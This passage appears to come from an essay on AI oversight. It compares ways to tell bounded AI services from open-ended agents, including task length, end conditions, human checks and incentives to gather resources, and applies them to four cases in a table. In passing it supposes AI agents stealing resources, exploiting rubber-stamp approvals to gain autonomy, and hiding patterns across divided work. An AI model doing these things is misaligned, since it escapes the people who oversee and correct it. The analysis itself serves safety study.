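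Drexler discusses the worry that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Rather than delegate the whole programme to one agent, he would have many systems do separate research tasks while people oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. Law and institutional rules often require this oversight, so he counts it as part of the task. Ngo doubted that complex work divides so easily. While writing his comments, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that understanding between services.

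Each point seems right for a different kind of work. Medical research has established stages at which people must give permission. Large software projects have fewer, so an AI on a long assignment is more likely to make strategic choices without the client's approval unless the client adds such stages.

This line is fairly easy to observe if there is a record of who wrote each task. Dividing the work doesn't obscure who chooses the tasks and can make it clearer, since somebody has to choose each new piece. The line also reflects the risk that an agent's scope will drift away from what anyone asked for, but not the risk of harm within a single task. However, the record can be misleading when a person approves whatever the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping, and they warn that a misaligned agent could use an inattentive user to gain more autonomy. Choosing the next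 task therefore depends partly on whether the person gives permission, which is a yes-or-no matter, and partly on how much thought they give it, which is a matter of degree.

### Whether people can check the work

A line could be drawn by whether people can check an agent's work before granting it more time, money or access, rather than by whether they choose its tasks. A person may choose every task and still know little about what the agent did on the last one.

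Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that AI systems get harder to check as their goals become more complex. People can check a system that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with human-written ones, but they may have nothing to compare with a long plan that trades one value against another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect overseers to need more help, such as layers of evaluation or tools for interpreting a model's internal reasoning.

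An organisation could measure how well its checks work by planting mistakes. Suppose the same reviewers, using the same methods, find 19 of 20 planted faults in a 500-line program but only four of 20 in a million-line one. They can check the small program but can't really check the large one. But somebody would still have to decide whether a detection rate of, say, 80% is enough. The rate also depends on the tools, since good automated tests can make a very long program easier to check than a short essay on strategy.

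Dividing work into small pieces makes each piece easier to inspect but can hide a pattern across the pieces, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. Checks therefore have to cover the accumulated result as well as the latest piece.

Working checks limit the damage to what an agent can do between them. The amount it can do between checks is a good measure of risk when people can undo the damage, but a check that follows an irreversible action is too late to prevent the harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, which an operator can often reset, from physical ones, where effects may be permanent.

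Approval also has to involve a real check. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval first, and argue that the two pose similar risks if a simple approval is all it takes. A formal approval step can therefore make a system count as a "service" without making it much safer.

### Incentives and accumulated failures

The remaining candidates concern the agent's incentives and its reach. The one most closely tied to the original risk is whether the agent has enough work left to make gathering resources worthwhile. However, the earlier calculation gave a different threshold for every kind of preparation, and an outsider can't find these thresholds without knowing which steps the agent can take and what it treats as a drawback.

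Dividing the work removes the incentive only if the agent's goals end with each piece. Two agents with identical task lists could therefore be on different sides of the line. This candidate line explains why longer work can be more dangerous, but it is a poor rule for classifying systems because a task list doesn't show which side an agent is on.

Another possible line is the point where failures stop accumulating as a task gets longer. The hazard condition defines this point exactly, but tests on finite tasks can't establish that an agent meets the condition. Dividing the work and adding checks and retries also changes the result.

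An agent that tried to carry out a plan lasting several years would today probably fail somewhere along the way. Unreliability therefore acts as a rough limit that nobody chose, although a failing agent can still do harm. If failures stopped accumulating, only the limits that people set on purpose would remain. A line based on reach matters for this reason, but it doesn't separate agents by their aims, since an agent with unlimited reach might still do only what its client asked.

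### Four cases

The table applies the six candidates to a translation request, a two-hour bug fix, Sumner's port of Bun and an OpenClaw assistant with its default schedule. The entries for the first two are based on ordinary versions of those jobs.

| Possible line | Translation request | Two-hour bug fix | Eleven-day code port | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Seconds of running time | Two hours of human time | 11 days of running time, roughly 6,000 hours of human time | At most ten minutes a run, with no limit on the total |
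| End condition | The text comes back | The tests pass and someone accepts the fix | The tests pass on six platforms and Sumner merges the code | None until the user stops it |
| Who chooses the next task | The user | The user chooses the bug, the agent chooses the steps | Sumner sets the aim and the workflows, while compiler errors and failing tests supply much of the work | The user, or partly the agent if it may rewrite its checklist |
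| Whether people can check before granting more | Yes, if someone reads both languages | Yes, by reading the change and running the tests | Partly, since the tests are extensive but Sumner did not read all the code | Only if the user looks, since the next run starts anyway |
| Whether gathering resources pays | Almost never | Only if it costs very little | Yes, for guides, tools and extra agents | Potentially always, if the agent counts future runs |
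| Whether failures stop accumulating | Not shown, and hardly matters | Not shown | Not shown, though tests and retries repaired many failures | Not shown, and a mistake in its notes may persist |

The port would take a person about 3,000 times as long as the bug fix, but both end with a result that a person accepts. Each of the assistant's runs is shorter than either task, but its work continues by default. A line based on hours would therefore separate the wrong cases, but one based on the end condition would separate the assistant from the other three.

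The other rows show that the port differed from a bug fix in more than length. Nobody could check it as thoroughly, preparation was much more valuable, and tests and compiler errors generated many tasks that Sumner had not written. These are differences of degree, and they matter for safety even though the port remained bounded. Several scales and at least one yes-or-no feature describe the cases better than a single scale does.

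Small changes to the instructions could move either of the last two cases across the line. If Sumner had told the agents to keep improving Bun after the merge and to choose the improvements themselves, the project would have lost both its end point and its fixed aim, even if no single task got longer. If an assistant's user set a final date, kept control of the checklist and allowed the assistant only to read a calendar and send reminders, the assistant would be a bounded service despite running for months.
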